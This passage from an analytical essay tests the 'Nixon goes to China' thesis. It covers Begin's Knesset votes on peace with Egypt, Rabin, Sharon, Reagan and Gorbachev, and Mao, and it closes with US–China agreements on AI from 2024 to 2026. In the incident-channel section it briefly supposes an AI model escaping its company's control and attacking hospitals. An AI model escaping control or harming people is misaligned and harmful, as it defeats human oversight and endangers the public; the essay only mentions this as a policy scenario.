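The motion let the government move the settlers only if it had agreed on everything else with Egypt in writing. The day before the vote, the CIA's *National Intelligence Daily Cable* (1978) reported that Labor's support made Begin's victory "virtually certain", but that many members of his own party, Herut, thought he was abandoning deeply held principles. Some members feared that removing settlements from Sinai would set a precedent for the West Bank, and that returning all of Sinai would set one for the Golan Heights. The Harvard Crimson mentions an informal count of 69 members, apparently those of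 the governing coalition, in which only 40 supported him.

Peres, who now led Labor, deplored the accords but said his party would vote for them because the alternative was worse, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Emotional All-day Debate in Knesset Focuses on Fate of Sinai Settlements*. Moshe Shamir, a novelist and member of Begin's own bloc, told the prime minister he did not trust his policies. Begin was hardest on the members who meant to abstain, saying they wanted to save their own souls while he, Sharon and the defence minister, Ezer Weizman, did the work for them.

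The Knesset approved the accords at 3:30 a.m. on 28 September 1978, by 84 votes to 19 with 17 abstentions. In March 1979, after a 28-hour debate, it approved the peace treaty by 95 to 18 with two abstentions (Jewish Telegraphic Agency, *Begin Congratulates Sadat on His Peace Move After Knesset Votes 95-18*). Begin's bloc, Likud, included Herut, and his main religious ally was the National Religious Party.

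| Party | Against, 1978 | Abstained, 1978 | Against, 1979 | Abstained, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likud | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| National Religious Party | 3 | – | 4 | 0 |
| Labor | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Communists | 4 | – | 5 | 0 |
| Others | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Party not recorded | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 17 | 18 | 2 |

In 1978 a third of Likud's 45 members refused to support their own prime minister on the accords, while about a fifth of Labor's 32 members are on record as refusing. Another five refusals have no recorded party. If they all came from Labor, the two parties refused at about the same rate.

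Labor supplied at most 26 of the 84 votes. The other 58 would have been enough even if all of Labor had voted against, making the result about 58 to 47. But nobody knew that beforehand, and more of Begin's own party might have rebelled if Labor's opposition had given them a chance of winning. Fewer might have rebelled, too, since a Likud member who knows that Labor's votes will carry the motion can vote against it without bringing down the government.

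If a Labor prime minister had proposed the same treaty to the same Knesset, with Begin leading the opposition to it, the Knesset would have rejected it. Likud and the National Religious Party had 57 of the 120 seats, and the communists and one small religious party, both of which opposed the real treaty, had six more. This exaggerates Labor's difficulty, because Labor would have been in government only if it had won more seats, but it would have needed nearly all of those extra seats to pass the treaty.

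Labor also got no concessions in return for its votes. Before the final vote in 1979, it proposed its own resolution, which approved the treaty but committed Israel to seek a territorial compromise in the West Bank. The Knesset rejected this, and Labor then voted for Begin's version. Begin didn't have to win the opposition's votes with concessions, as Obama tried to do with New START, because Labor was unwilling to vote against peace with Egypt.

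Among the rebels on the right, Moshe Arens, who chaired the foreign affairs and security committee, voted against the treaty, and the speaker, Yitzhak Shamir, abstained. Shamir became prime minister in 1983, with Arens as his defence minister, and they kept the treaty. Two other rebels, Geula Cohen and Moshe Shamir, founded a party to oppose it, but the party took only three seats in the 1981 election, which Begin narrowly won.

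### What Israelis thought

Goldfien cites polls taken just before the 1978 vote, in which 75 per cent of Israelis supported the accords and 78 per cent supported the concessions to Egypt. He also quotes the Israeli scholar Yaacov Bar-Siman-Tov, who thinks Begin's reputation persuaded people. In his view, which closely matches Cukierman and Tommasi's theory, Israelis reasoned that if a man with Begin's beliefs had accepted such concessions, there must be "no other choice".

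The polls don't show that people reasoned this way, because nobody asked Israelis what they would have thought of the same accords from Peres. Israelis had also seen Sadat come to Jerusalem, at obvious risk to his life, and tell them he wanted peace, so they had less need to judge his intentions by Begin's reputation.

Knesset members are also poor evidence for the theory. Labor voted for accords that its leader deplored, so it can't have been relying on Begin's judgement. Those who had shared his beliefs longest were the most likely to say he had given in to pressure. His reputation probably did more to persuade ordinary voters than politicians, who already had firm views about Sinai.

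### The war, American aid and the importance of Sinai

Many historians put more weight on the war of October 1973 than on either leader's reputation. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel, which lost more than 2,500 soldiers before it recovered. Israelis could no longer assume that holding Sinai kept them safe, and sending his army across the Suez Canal had won Sadat enough prestige to negotiate without looking defeated. By the time Begin took office, Labor governments had already made two withdrawals in Sinai after the war.

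Carter could also pay for the peace. After Israel and Egypt signed the treaty, the United States provided about $3 billion in grants and loans to Israel, including $800 million to replace its air bases in Sinai, and about $1.8 billion to Egypt. The treaty required Israel to withdraw over three years and limited Egypt to one division, with up to 230 tanks, in the part of Sinai nearest the canal. Only United Nations forces and Egyptian police could be stationed next to the border. Keeping most of the desert between the two armies gave Israelis less reason to worry about Sadat's sincerity, and the terms would have been just as reassuring if a dove had signed them.

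Sinai also mattered less to Begin than the West Bank did. He called the West Bank by its biblical names, Judea and Samaria, and believed it belonged to the Jewish people by right, but he made no such claim to Sinai. Labor governments had founded most of the settlements in Sinai, for strategic reasons, and Dayan had once said he would rather have Sharm el-Sheikh, at the peninsula's southern tip, without peace than peace without Sharm el-Sheikh. Labor may have been the more hawkish party on Sinai, which would explain why Peres thought the concessions too great.

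Making peace with Egypt was less of a departure from Begin's hawkish views than his reputation suggested. He told the Knesset that Syria would not dare to attack once Egypt had left the conflict. Peace with Egypt would also make it easier for Israel to hold the West Bank, so a hawk could support the treaty without softening his views. Palestinians would have been unwise to take Begin's reluctant concessions as a sign of more to come.

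### Autonomy for the Palestinians

The second Camp David document promised the Palestinians of the West Bank and Gaza "full autonomy" for up to five years under a council they would elect. Israel would withdraw its military government and move its remaining troops to agreed places. By the third year, Egypt, Israel, Jordan and elected Palestinians would start negotiating the territories' permanent status. The English text recognised the "legitimate rights of the Palestinian people". The Hebrew translation given to the Knesset called the Palestinians the Arabs of the Land of Israel, and called the West Bank Judea and Samaria.

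Dayan assured Knesset members that the accords did not promise a Palestinian state and that the army would stay in the West Bank, as the Center for Israel Education's *Remarks by Foreign Minister Moshe Dayan at the Knesset* records. The CIA expected the criticism in the debate to harden Israel's position in the autonomy talks, and that position did harden. Jordan refused to join the talks, and the Palestine Liberation Organization rejected them. Begin put the leader of the National Religious Party in charge of Israel's side. Dayan resigned in October 1979, largely over this policy, and Weizman resigned in 1980. The talks had achieved almost nothing when Israel's invasion of Lebanon ended them in 1982. By 1983 the West Bank had more than 20,000 settlers, about four times as many as when Begin took office.

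Begin could probably have found the votes for a more generous policy, since Labor wanted to give up part of the West Bank. But he didn't want one, so he was the obstacle himself, as Wilson was with the Versailles Treaty.

### What peace did to Sadat

Sadat faced no competitive election, and most accounts agree that Egyptian public opinion hardly restrained him. His police broke up student protests against his trip to Jerusalem. Two foreign ministers resigned over his diplomacy, one before that trip and one at Camp David, and he largely acted as his own foreign minister. He held a referendum on the treaty in April 1979, but the official result, more than 99 per cent in favour, is very weak evidence of what Egyptians thought.

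The Arab League suspended Egypt in March 1979 and moved its headquarters from Cairo to Tunis. Most of its members broke off relations with Cairo, accusing Sadat of making a separate peace and abandoning the Palestinians. The failure of the autonomy talks made that charge hard to answer, so the firmness on the West Bank that calmed Begin's own party hurt Sadat.

In September 1981 Sadat arrested more than 1,500 of his critics, from Islamists to liberals. On 6 October Islamist soldiers shot him dead at a parade celebrating Egypt's crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973. They killed him partly because they hated the treaty with Israel, but also because they wanted an Islamic state and were angry about the arrests. His vice-president, Hosni Mubarak, succeeded him and kept the treaty, and Israel left its last settlements in Sinai in April 1982.

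### Rabin in 1993 and Sharon in 2005

Begin had both a hawkish record and a hawkish party, so it is unclear from his case which helped him more. Rabin had a hawkish record but not a hawkish party. He had been the army's chief of staff in 1967, and as defence minister he had used force against the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987. But he led Labor, and Fehrs (2008), in *Tough Talk, Cheap Talk, and Babbling*, classes his 1990s government as dovish.

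In September 1993 Rabin asked the Knesset to approve the Oslo accord with the Palestine Liberation Organization. Likud, now under Benjamin Netanyahu, opposed it and hoped to force an early election. Both parties begged the rabbi who guided Shas, a religious party with six seats, for support. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel's Parliament Votes 'Yes' On Peace Plan With Palestinians* reports that Labor quietly warned Shas that its schools could lose their state subsidies. The rabbi told his members not to vote against the accord, and it passed by 61 votes to 50. Rabin's military record may have reassured some voters, but it did not bring him the opposition's votes in the Knesset. In October 1995 the Knesset approved a second agreement by only 61 to 59, and a month later an Israeli opposed to the accords murdered him.

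Netanyahu found it much easier to get approval for a deal with the same Palestinian leadership once he was prime minister himself. In 1998 he agreed to withdraw from more of the West Bank, and the Knesset approved the deal by 75 votes to 19, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Knesset Approves Wye Memorandum* (1998). Labor supported him, but his right-wing allies then brought down his government, and he lost the 1999 election to Barak.

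Sharon had a hawkish record and led Likud when he decided to remove every Israeli settlement from Gaza. He asked the Palestinians for nothing in return, so the plan wasn't a peace agreement, and Israelis could support it without trusting anyone's promises. The Knesset approved it in October 2004 by 67 votes to 45. Israel National News, a right-wing outlet, reported that one Likud minister voted for the plan because he feared dismissal. It also reported that Netanyahu voted for the plan and minutes later threatened to resign unless Sharon held a referendum.

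Seventeen of Likud's 40 Knesset members voted against Sharon, so he, unlike Begin, would have lost if Labor had opposed him. Labor joined his government in January 2005 to keep it in power, and that August the army removed about 8,000 settlers. By November Sharon could no longer control Likud, and he left to found his own party.

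## Whether a rival prefers to deal with a hawk or a dove

Begin's reputation helped him in Israel, but there would have been no treaty if Sadat had refused to deal with him. A rival wants a leader who can get an agreement approved at home and who means to keep it. Hawks are more likely to get that approval, but doves are easier to believe when they say they want peace.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival thinks a hawk has an 80 per cent chance of getting a deal approved and a 40 per cent chance of being sincere, while a dove has a 50 per cent chance of approval and a 70 per cent chance of being sincere. If approval and sincerity are independent, the chance of getting both is 32 per cent with the hawk and 35 per cent with the dove, so the rival has little reason to prefer either. If the dove's chance of approval were only 30 per cent, the chance of getting both from the dove would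 fall to 21 per cent, and the rival should prefer the hawk. If neither leader needed anyone's approval, only sincerity would matter, and the rival should much prefer the dove, at 70 per cent to the hawk's 40.

### How Americans judge a Russian peace offer

Mattes and Weeks had used the story of President Richards to measure the hawk's advantage at home. In April and May 2021 they ran two experiments, with 2,186 and 2,389 Americans, in which the foreign leader was the hawk or dove. A Russian president, known for preferring either military or diplomatic solutions, says he hopes for common ground with the United States and closes either one of his Arctic bases or all but two. In one experiment the United States starts with nine bases there and Russia with seven, and in the other the numbers are reversed. Respondents then said whether the American president should build more bases, keep the same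 number or close some.

| Bases at the start | Russian gesture | Wanted to close American bases | Extra support if the Russian was a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 9, Russia 7 | Closes one | 37% | 16 points |
| US 9, Russia 7 | Closes five | 45% | 12 points |
| US 7, Russia 9 | Closes one | 18% | Under 3 points |
| US 7, Russia 9 | Closes seven | 44% | 6 points |

The dove did better than the hawk in every version, but in one the gap was under 3 points and could easily be due to chance. In that version, Russia would still have had more bases than the United States after closing one, and hardly anyone wanted to give up an American base, whichever leader asked.

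Mattes and Weeks found no good evidence that a larger gesture helped a hawk catch up with a dove, although they had expected it to. When the Russian leader closed five bases instead of one, the dove's lead shrank from 16 points to 12, a change small enough to be due to chance. In the other experiment, the dove's lead was slightly wider after the larger gesture.

Respondents were 31 percentage points more likely to think the Russian wanted peace if he had a reputation as a dove. When the United States was the stronger side, people who thought he wanted peace were about 16 points more likely to favour closing bases. Multiplying the two figures suggests that perceived sincerity explains only about 5 points of the dove's 16-point advantage. Either one survey question measured sincerity poorly, or most of his advantage came from something else. Mattes and Weeks found no sign that Americans preferred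 to respond to a dove because he would be easy to exploit, or that they responded to a hawk for fear of what he might do if they refused.

In these experiments, Americans judged a foreign autocrat. The "Nixon goes to China" thesis usually concerns the opposite case, in which an autocrat judges an elected American. The story also gave respondents no reason to wonder whether the Russian could get his policy accepted at home, although the ability to do so is a hawk's main attraction to a rival. Mattes and Weeks found that the respondents who most resembled politicians in age, education, income and interest in politics reacted much like everyone else. But they accept that real officials may have heard that hawks can win support for peace at home, and may be more willing to deal with them for that reason.

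### What the rival can get from each

Even a rival that trusts both leaders equally will care about the terms. Clare (2014), in *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, argues that a rival should concede more to a dove whose domestic opponents are hawks, because a dove who wins no concessions may lose office to one of them. In his data, doves were indeed more likely than hawks to win important concessions, which he attributes to their bargaining position rather than their friendliness. In Putnam's terms, the dove gains from being weak at home, much as the American negotiators in Panama gained from needing the votes of 67 senators.

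Doves who open talks only when they expect a good response would also have a better record than hawks, even if no rival cared who replaced them. A rival's incentive to keep a dove in office also does not always lead to a deal. In 2000 the Palestinian leadership had good reason to keep Barak in office and Sharon out, but it did not make a deal with Barak. Schultz's model shows that a rival that helps a dove win an election may not keep cooperating afterwards.

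*International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a rival can usually demand more from a dove. In its model, the rival offers to cooperate in exchange for policy concessions. An election follows, after which the leader of the other country can try to renegotiate. The table uses the numbers from the paper's main example, multiplied by 100.

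| Outcome | Rival | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with no concession | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Agreement with a medium concession | 56 | 39 | 14 |
| Agreement with a large concession | 89 | 6 | −19 |

A dove will sign an agreement that makes a large concession to the rival, because he values cooperation enough to gain 6 points from it. A hawk who considers only the present would not go beyond the medium concession. But if a hawk wins the election after a dove has made a large concession, he can credibly threaten to cancel the agreement, since he would rather have nothing than lose 19 points. The rival then gives up the concession to keep the agreement. A dove can't make the same threat, because everyone knows he would lose by carrying it out.

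The rival therefore has to consider how soon a hawk might take over. Suppose the election is a toss-up that the agreement won't affect, the next term lasts four years, and the rival cares equally about every month. If a dove is in office, the rival should demand the large concession when the election is more than 16 months away. Between 16 and 5 months before the election, it should settle for the medium concession, which would survive a change of government. After that, it should wait to see who wins. If a hawk is in office, the rival should propose the medium concession until about five months before the election, and then wait.

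If the agreement does affect the election, a rival may ask for less from a dove. Voters who dislike large concessions will vote out a dove who makes one and elect a hawk who will take it back. Melnick and Smith find that the rival is then less likely to ask for a large concession. This is close to Clare's argument, although the rival is still asking for as much as it thinks it can keep.

A sitting hawk can be a bad partner before an election if voters are thinking about what each candidate would negotiate next. Without an agreement, voters expect the dove to make a large concession and the hawk only a medium one, so they have a reason to keep the hawk. If he signs the medium agreement now, they will get the same terms from either candidate, and he loses that advantage. A hawk who cares enough about re-election will therefore reject an agreement he likes.

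Melnick and Smith illustrate the model with the Iran nuclear deal. Donald Trump was willing to walk away from it, which should have given him the power to renegotiate. He withdrew in 2018, but Iran didn't offer better terms. In 2021 Iranians elected Ebrahim Raisi, who was more hawkish than his predecessor and wanted more sanctions relief before reviving the agreement. In the model, the hawk's threat works because the rival would accept any agreement rather than have none. Iran evidently wouldn't, and voters or hard-liners at home may prevent a rival from doing so.

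### Why elections change the answer

Goldfien argues that a rival's preference should depend on whether voters can remove the leader it is dealing with. An elected leader has to convince the public, so his counterpart should value a hawk, who is less likely to waste everyone's time on a deal he can't deliver. An autocrat can carry out his policy whether the public believes in it or not. His counterpart can stop worrying about approval and look for somebody who wants peace, which means a dove. Goldfien summarises each type of leader's chances of achieving a rapprochement as follows:

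| | Democratic | Autocratic |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | Low | High |
| Hawk | High | Low |

The most promising pair is therefore a democratic hawk and an autocratic dove. They also help each other, because a foreign dove makes peace look safer to the hawk's voters. Mattes and Weeks's experiments support this part of the argument, since their respondents were judging the leader of a still undemocratic Russia.

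Goldfien says his theory explains why Israel made peace in the 1990s with King Hussein of Jordan, an autocratic dove, but not with Hafez al-Assad of Syria, an autocratic hawk. However, Rabin, the Israeli prime minister who signed the treaty with Jordan, had a soldier's record but led a government that Fehrs classes as dovish. Hussein had also given up his claim to the West Bank in 1988 and was asking for much less land than Assad, who wanted the Golan Heights back.

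Many autocrats answer to somebody, such as a party leadership or a group of generals. Goldfien thinks these people know enough about foreign affairs not to need a leader's reputation as a guide, and so have less reason than voters to trust a hawk over a dove.

This is convincing as far as information goes, but Begin had an advantage that didn't depend on anyone's ignorance. Because he was prime minister, he wasn't leading the opposition to peace, as he could have done against a dove. An autocracy can have a hawkish faction too, and its members may object to peace because they dislike the terms or because their careers depend on the rivalry. Better information wouldn't make them more willing to support a dove. A hawkish autocrat might keep them quiet because he has always been their leader.

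### Reagan and Gorbachev

Goldfien's main evidence is the end of the Cold War. Reagan entered politics as an anti-communist, and in 1976 he ran against Ford as a critic of détente, the easing of relations with Moscow that Nixon had pursued. At his first press conference as president, he called détente a "one-way street". Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, had considered the invasion of Afghanistan a mistake from the start. He had visited Britain in 1984 and called for the elimination of nuclear weapons.

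Gorbachev made little effort to reassure Soviet hawks. In the summer of 1985 he replaced Andrei Gromyko, who had been foreign minister since 1957, with Eduard Shevardnadze, who had almost no diplomatic experience. Jack Matlock, the White House's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, called it a "brilliant tactical move" that put Gorbachev in direct charge of foreign policy. An elected dove might have kept Gromyko as protection against hawkish critics, as Democratic presidents have appointed Republicans to run the Pentagon. Goldfien found no evidence that Reagan ever feared Soviet public opinion would stop Gorbachev from carrying out an agreement.

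To prepare for their first summit, in Geneva that November, Reagan dictated a memorandum that the National Security Archive has published. He planned to tell Gorbachev, probably in private, that without a verifiable agreement to reduce arms there would be an arms race, which the United States would not let the Soviet Union win. He also wanted them to agree on further meetings, perhaps in Moscow in early 1987. After Gorbachev wrote to him proposing nuclear reductions, some officials wanted to dismiss the letter as a publicity stunt. Reagan refused, and noted in his diary that the administration would be "hard put to explain" rejecting the proposal.

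In December 1987 Gorbachev came to Washington to sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Twice as many Americans viewed him favourably as unfavourably, and 60 per cent thought he was different from earlier Soviet leaders. Dealing with a dove had apparently made it easier for Reagan, a hawk, to win support for the treaty, as Goldfien's theory predicts.

It is harder to show that Gorbachev wanted to deal with a hawk. The best evidence is *A President Who Listened* (2004), the tribute he wrote when Reagan died. He wrote that he didn't know whether he could have reached and carried out the same agreements with anybody else, and that what mattered most to him was that Reagan "had the trust of the American people". But in the text on the Gorbachev Foundation's website, he concedes that Reagan was a man of the right, then praises him for not being dogmatic and for wanting to negotiate.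 He valued both Reagan's standing at home and the qualities one would look for in a dove. People are also generous in obituaries, and this one appeared more than fifteen years after the events.

In July 1986 Nixon visited Moscow and advised Gorbachev to deal with Reagan rather than wait for a softer president. According to the journalist James Mann, whom Goldfien cites, Gorbachev needed "little persuading". A month earlier an American official had made a similar argument in a spoof memorandum to Gorbachev from one of his advisers. One version, *U.S. Policy and Our Dilemma* (1986), is in Matlock's files at the Reagan Library. In the version in the State Department's official series, the Office of the Historian's *Mock Memorandum From Soviet Foreign Policy Assistant Chernyayev*, the adviser recalls an earlier recommendation to wait out President Ford in 1976. He says this only got them Carter,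 who couldn't have got a treaty through the Senate even if it gave America a piece of Siberia.

Nixon made the case for dealing with a hawk to reporters in 1971, to Mao in 1972 and to Gorbachev in 1986. Much of the evidence that communist leaders preferred hawks consists of Americans telling them that they should. Gorbachev may well have agreed, but Reagan was president until January 1989, and Gorbachev's only alternative to dealing with him was to wait for his successor.

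Reagan's reputation also caused problems in Moscow. In July 1986 his national security adviser, Poindexter, told him that Soviet officials suspected some people in the administration of wanting no agreement at all (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, 1986). The complaint may have been a bargaining tactic, since Poindexter thought Gorbachev was pressing for at least one arms agreement before he came to Washington. Even so, Mattes and Weeks would expect a rival to suspect this of a hawk.

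Reagan seems to have overcome the suspicion by persuading Gorbachev that he was not much of a hawk in private. The historian Melvyn Leffler thinks that Reagan's sincerity, goodwill and wish to abolish nuclear weapons reassured Gorbachev, but that Gorbachev also valued Reagan's ability to make a deal stick. *Reagan and Gorbachev*, a Brookings review of Matlock's book on the two leaders, likewise emphasises Reagan's attempts to convince Gorbachev that American defence policy did not threaten legitimate Soviet interests.

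The timing suggests that Gorbachev's dovishness mattered more than Reagan's hawkishness. Reagan's reputation as a hawk was clearly not enough by itself, because relations stayed terrible for his first four years as president, under three older Soviet leaders, and improved after Gorbachev replaced the last of them. But Reagan's own attitude had also softened by then, and the Soviet economy was in trouble, which might have pushed even a less dovish leader towards cutting the cost of the arms race.

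Gorbachev did face colleagues who could remove him. In August 1991 a group that included his defence minister and the head of the KGB detained him and tried to take power. They were mainly trying to prevent the break-up of the Soviet Union, and the Cold War was already over, so the attempted coup is only weak evidence that dovish autocrats are in danger. Still, Gorbachev had appointed several of the plotters himself, and he was lucky that they carried out the coup badly.

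### Sadat, Mao and other awkward cases

Goldfien's other case is the peace between Begin and Sadat. He chose the two cases because they differ in many ways. Egypt and Israel shared a border and had a territorial dispute, neither of which was true of the superpowers in any important sense. Sadat had few powerful colleagues to fear, while Gorbachev had many. If the same kind of pair made peace in such different circumstances, the circumstances are less likely to explain the peace.

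But both cases pair a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, and both succeeded. To learn whether such pairs have better prospects than others, one would also need to know how often they fail and how often other pairs succeed. Goldfien recognises that his design doesn't provide this comparison, and suggests a study of all the rivalries on record.

Goldfien may also have only one autocratic dove, because Sadat's classification is disputed. Cukierman and Tommasi count Sadat as a hawk because he launched a surprise attack on Israel in 1973. Goldfien classifies leaders by what they believed before and soon after they took office, so that he doesn't call them doves just because they later made peace. By that standard, he has a good case for calling Sadat a dove. At the funeral of his predecessor, Gamal Abdel Nasser, in 1970, Sadat told an American envoy that all he wanted was peace, and within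 months he had proposed an agreement to reopen the Suez Canal. But most of this evidence comes from American diplomats, whom Sadat was trying to win over.

Sadat may have been a dove whom Israelis took for a hawk. Goldfien assumes that a leader's real preferences usually match his reputation, but Sadat's do not seem to have matched his before November 1977. If Israelis trusted him because he had risked his life by coming to Jerusalem, his gesture earned the trust that the theory attributes to reputation. A hawk might have won them over in the same way, although the larger gestures in Mattes and Weeks's experiments didn't close the gap between hawks and doves.

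Mao is a more serious difficulty because he took part in the visit that gave the thesis its name. He had sent an army to fight the Americans in Korea and, according to the Ford Library's memorandum, was personally responsible for worsening the quarrel with Moscow. Goldfien cites him as a foreign leader who preferred hawks, relying on the remark that was really Nixon's, but doesn't ask whether Mao was a hawk himself. According to Goldfien's table, an autocratic hawk should have had a low chance of achieving a rapprochement.

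The evidence is mixed on whether Mao was less hawkish than he sounded. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation between Chairman Mao Zedong and President Richard Nixon* (1972) records him joking that people like him "sound a lot of big cannons", such as calls for the whole world to defeat imperialism. But he also told Nixon that he had personally insisted on settling the major disputes before allowing even trade or visits, and had only recently changed his mind. Counting him as a dove because he changed his mind would make the theory impossible to disprove in his case.

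Mao's reputation may have helped him at home much as Nixon's did. He told Nixon that a "reactionary group" in China had opposed contact with the Americans and had fled abroad by plane. He meant Lin Biao, his defence minister and chosen successor, who died when his plane crashed in Mongolia in September 1971. Historians doubt that policy towards America was the main reason for Lin's flight. Still, Chinese officials who thought that receiving Nixon betrayed the revolution would have found it much harder to accuse Mao of not being revolutionary enough than to accuse Zhou Enlai, who did most of the negotiating.

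Nixon and Mao did not establish full diplomatic relations, but the Association for Asian Studies' *The Nixon-Mao Summit* credits them with a dramatic revival of trade, travel and exchanges, which is enough for a rapprochement as Goldfien defines it. Carter and Deng Xiaoping established full relations in 1979. Goldfien counts Carter as a dove, and Mattes and Weeks mention Deng as a hawk, so theirs was the pairing with the worst prospects in the table.

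Willy Brandt's 1970 treaty with Moscow arguably came from the same unpromising pairing of a dove with a hawkish rival. Brandt was an elected dove, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had sent tanks into Prague two years earlier. Brezhnev also wanted better relations with the West, so calling him a hawk is debatable. Goldfien says only that such pairs are less likely to succeed, which a couple of exceptions can't refute, although his article examines only the same number of cases.

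Most of these autocrats had a pressing reason to want better relations with an old enemy. Sadat wanted Sinai back, and Gorbachev needed to spend less on weapons. Mao had a hostile Soviet army on his border, which by Nixon's account was larger than the Soviet force facing Western Europe. A strong enough reason can apparently make up for a hawkish temperament. Goldfien thinks a dovish leader in Beijing could do as much to end today's rivalry as a hawkish one in the West. Mao's example suggests a Chinese hawk could do it too, although Xi Jinping has no comparable threat on his border to push him towards Washington.

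## What Biden and Trump agreed with China on AI

Xi Jinping has dealt with both a Democratic and a Republican president on artificial intelligence, whereas nobody can know how Mao would have treated Hubert Humphrey if Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968. Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says they also reached a much broader understanding about AI in war, but the Chinese government's account of their meeting doesn't mention it.

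### Biden's talks in Geneva and Lima

In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to have experts from their governments discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to The White House (2024), the American delegation explained its approach to AI safety, complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and said the two countries should keep lines of communication open. The White House announced no agreement and no date for another meeting. The Chinese delegation also complained, about American restrictions on China's AI industry.

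Biden was fairly tough on Beijing. On the day of the Geneva talks he announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars, and since October 2022 his administration had barred American companies from selling their best AI chips to China.

Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima on 16 November 2024, eleven days after Trump won the presidential election. Both governments reported afterwards that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had adopted this policy in 2022, so Biden conceded nothing, but China had never publicly committed to it before. Neither country offered the other a way to verify its compliance. Like Obama when he announced the opening to Cuba, Biden had no more elections to face.

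The experts did not meet again. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, describes a two-year freeze in formal talks after Geneva. In Schultz's model, a hawk who succeeds a dove may end the cooperation the dove began, but these talks had already lapsed during Biden's last eight months in office, so Trump is not solely responsible. The statement on nuclear weapons has lasted better than the talks. In May 2026 Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, was proposing to extend it to Britain, France and Russia.

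### From a trade truce to the Beijing visit

Trump showed little interest in discussing AI safety with China during his first year back in office. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed a truce in their trade war. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises about fentanyl ingredients, rare earth minerals and retaliation against American chipmakers. AI came up as a matter of trade, with Trump telling reporters that China would talk to Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, about buying "a lot of the chips", though not its newest type, Blackwell (Fortune, 2025). That December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, one generation older, to approved Chinese customers. Xi had "responded positively", according to Corstorphan's *Donald Trump announces US-China Nvidia H200 AI chip deal*.

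By the following spring, AI models had become very good at finding security flaws. As Trump prepared to leave for Beijing in May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the newest models had found vulnerabilities experts had missed for decades, and thought he was right to put AI on the agenda.

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists results including 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods and renewed Chinese approval for more than 400 American beef plants, but does not mention AI. On the flight home, Trump said that he and the Chinese had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to Briefs' *Trump Says He And Xi Talked AI Guardrails. Nothing Got Signed* (2026). Bessent was much more enthusiastic. According to aisafetychina, he counted planned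 talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists.

Beijing confirmed the agreement in writing on 19 May, when a foreign ministry spokesman said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had expected talks within four to eight weeks. But in July officials were planning them for September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which described them as the first such talks of Trump's administration.

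### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Officials from both countries finally discussed AI during trade consultations on the weekend before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

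This time both governments put the results in writing, the Americans in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two accounts match closely. The countries would establish a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Americans said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese said in November.

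The White House announced that both countries had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, but the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout. It listed the dialogue seventh of eight results, between cooperation against drug traffickers and the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

Neither government defined an incident, although some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained how serious an incident must be or what each government would tell the other. If an American company lost control of a model that then attacked Chinese hospitals, Washington would presumably call Beijing. It is much less clear that it would call about a model that nearly escaped,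 although such a warning might be more useful.

According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, soon wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but would not let it "drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

### What Bessent announced after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump spoke against global regulation of AI there, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. The account presents this as Xi's view, not as something he and Trump had agreed.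 It doesn't mention whether the dialogue promised for November had taken place.

The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed on a far more specific kind of "human involvement". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no agreement about military decisions.

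If the agreement exists, it covers far more than Biden's statement on nuclear weapons. But Bessent described two different rules in one sentence, a broad one about military decisions and a narrower one about major military actions. Diplomats write agreements down partly to settle such ambiguities. A drone that picks its own target is making a military decision, so the broader rule would forbid it. The narrower rule might allow whole fleets of these drones, since few generals would call a single drone strike a major military action.

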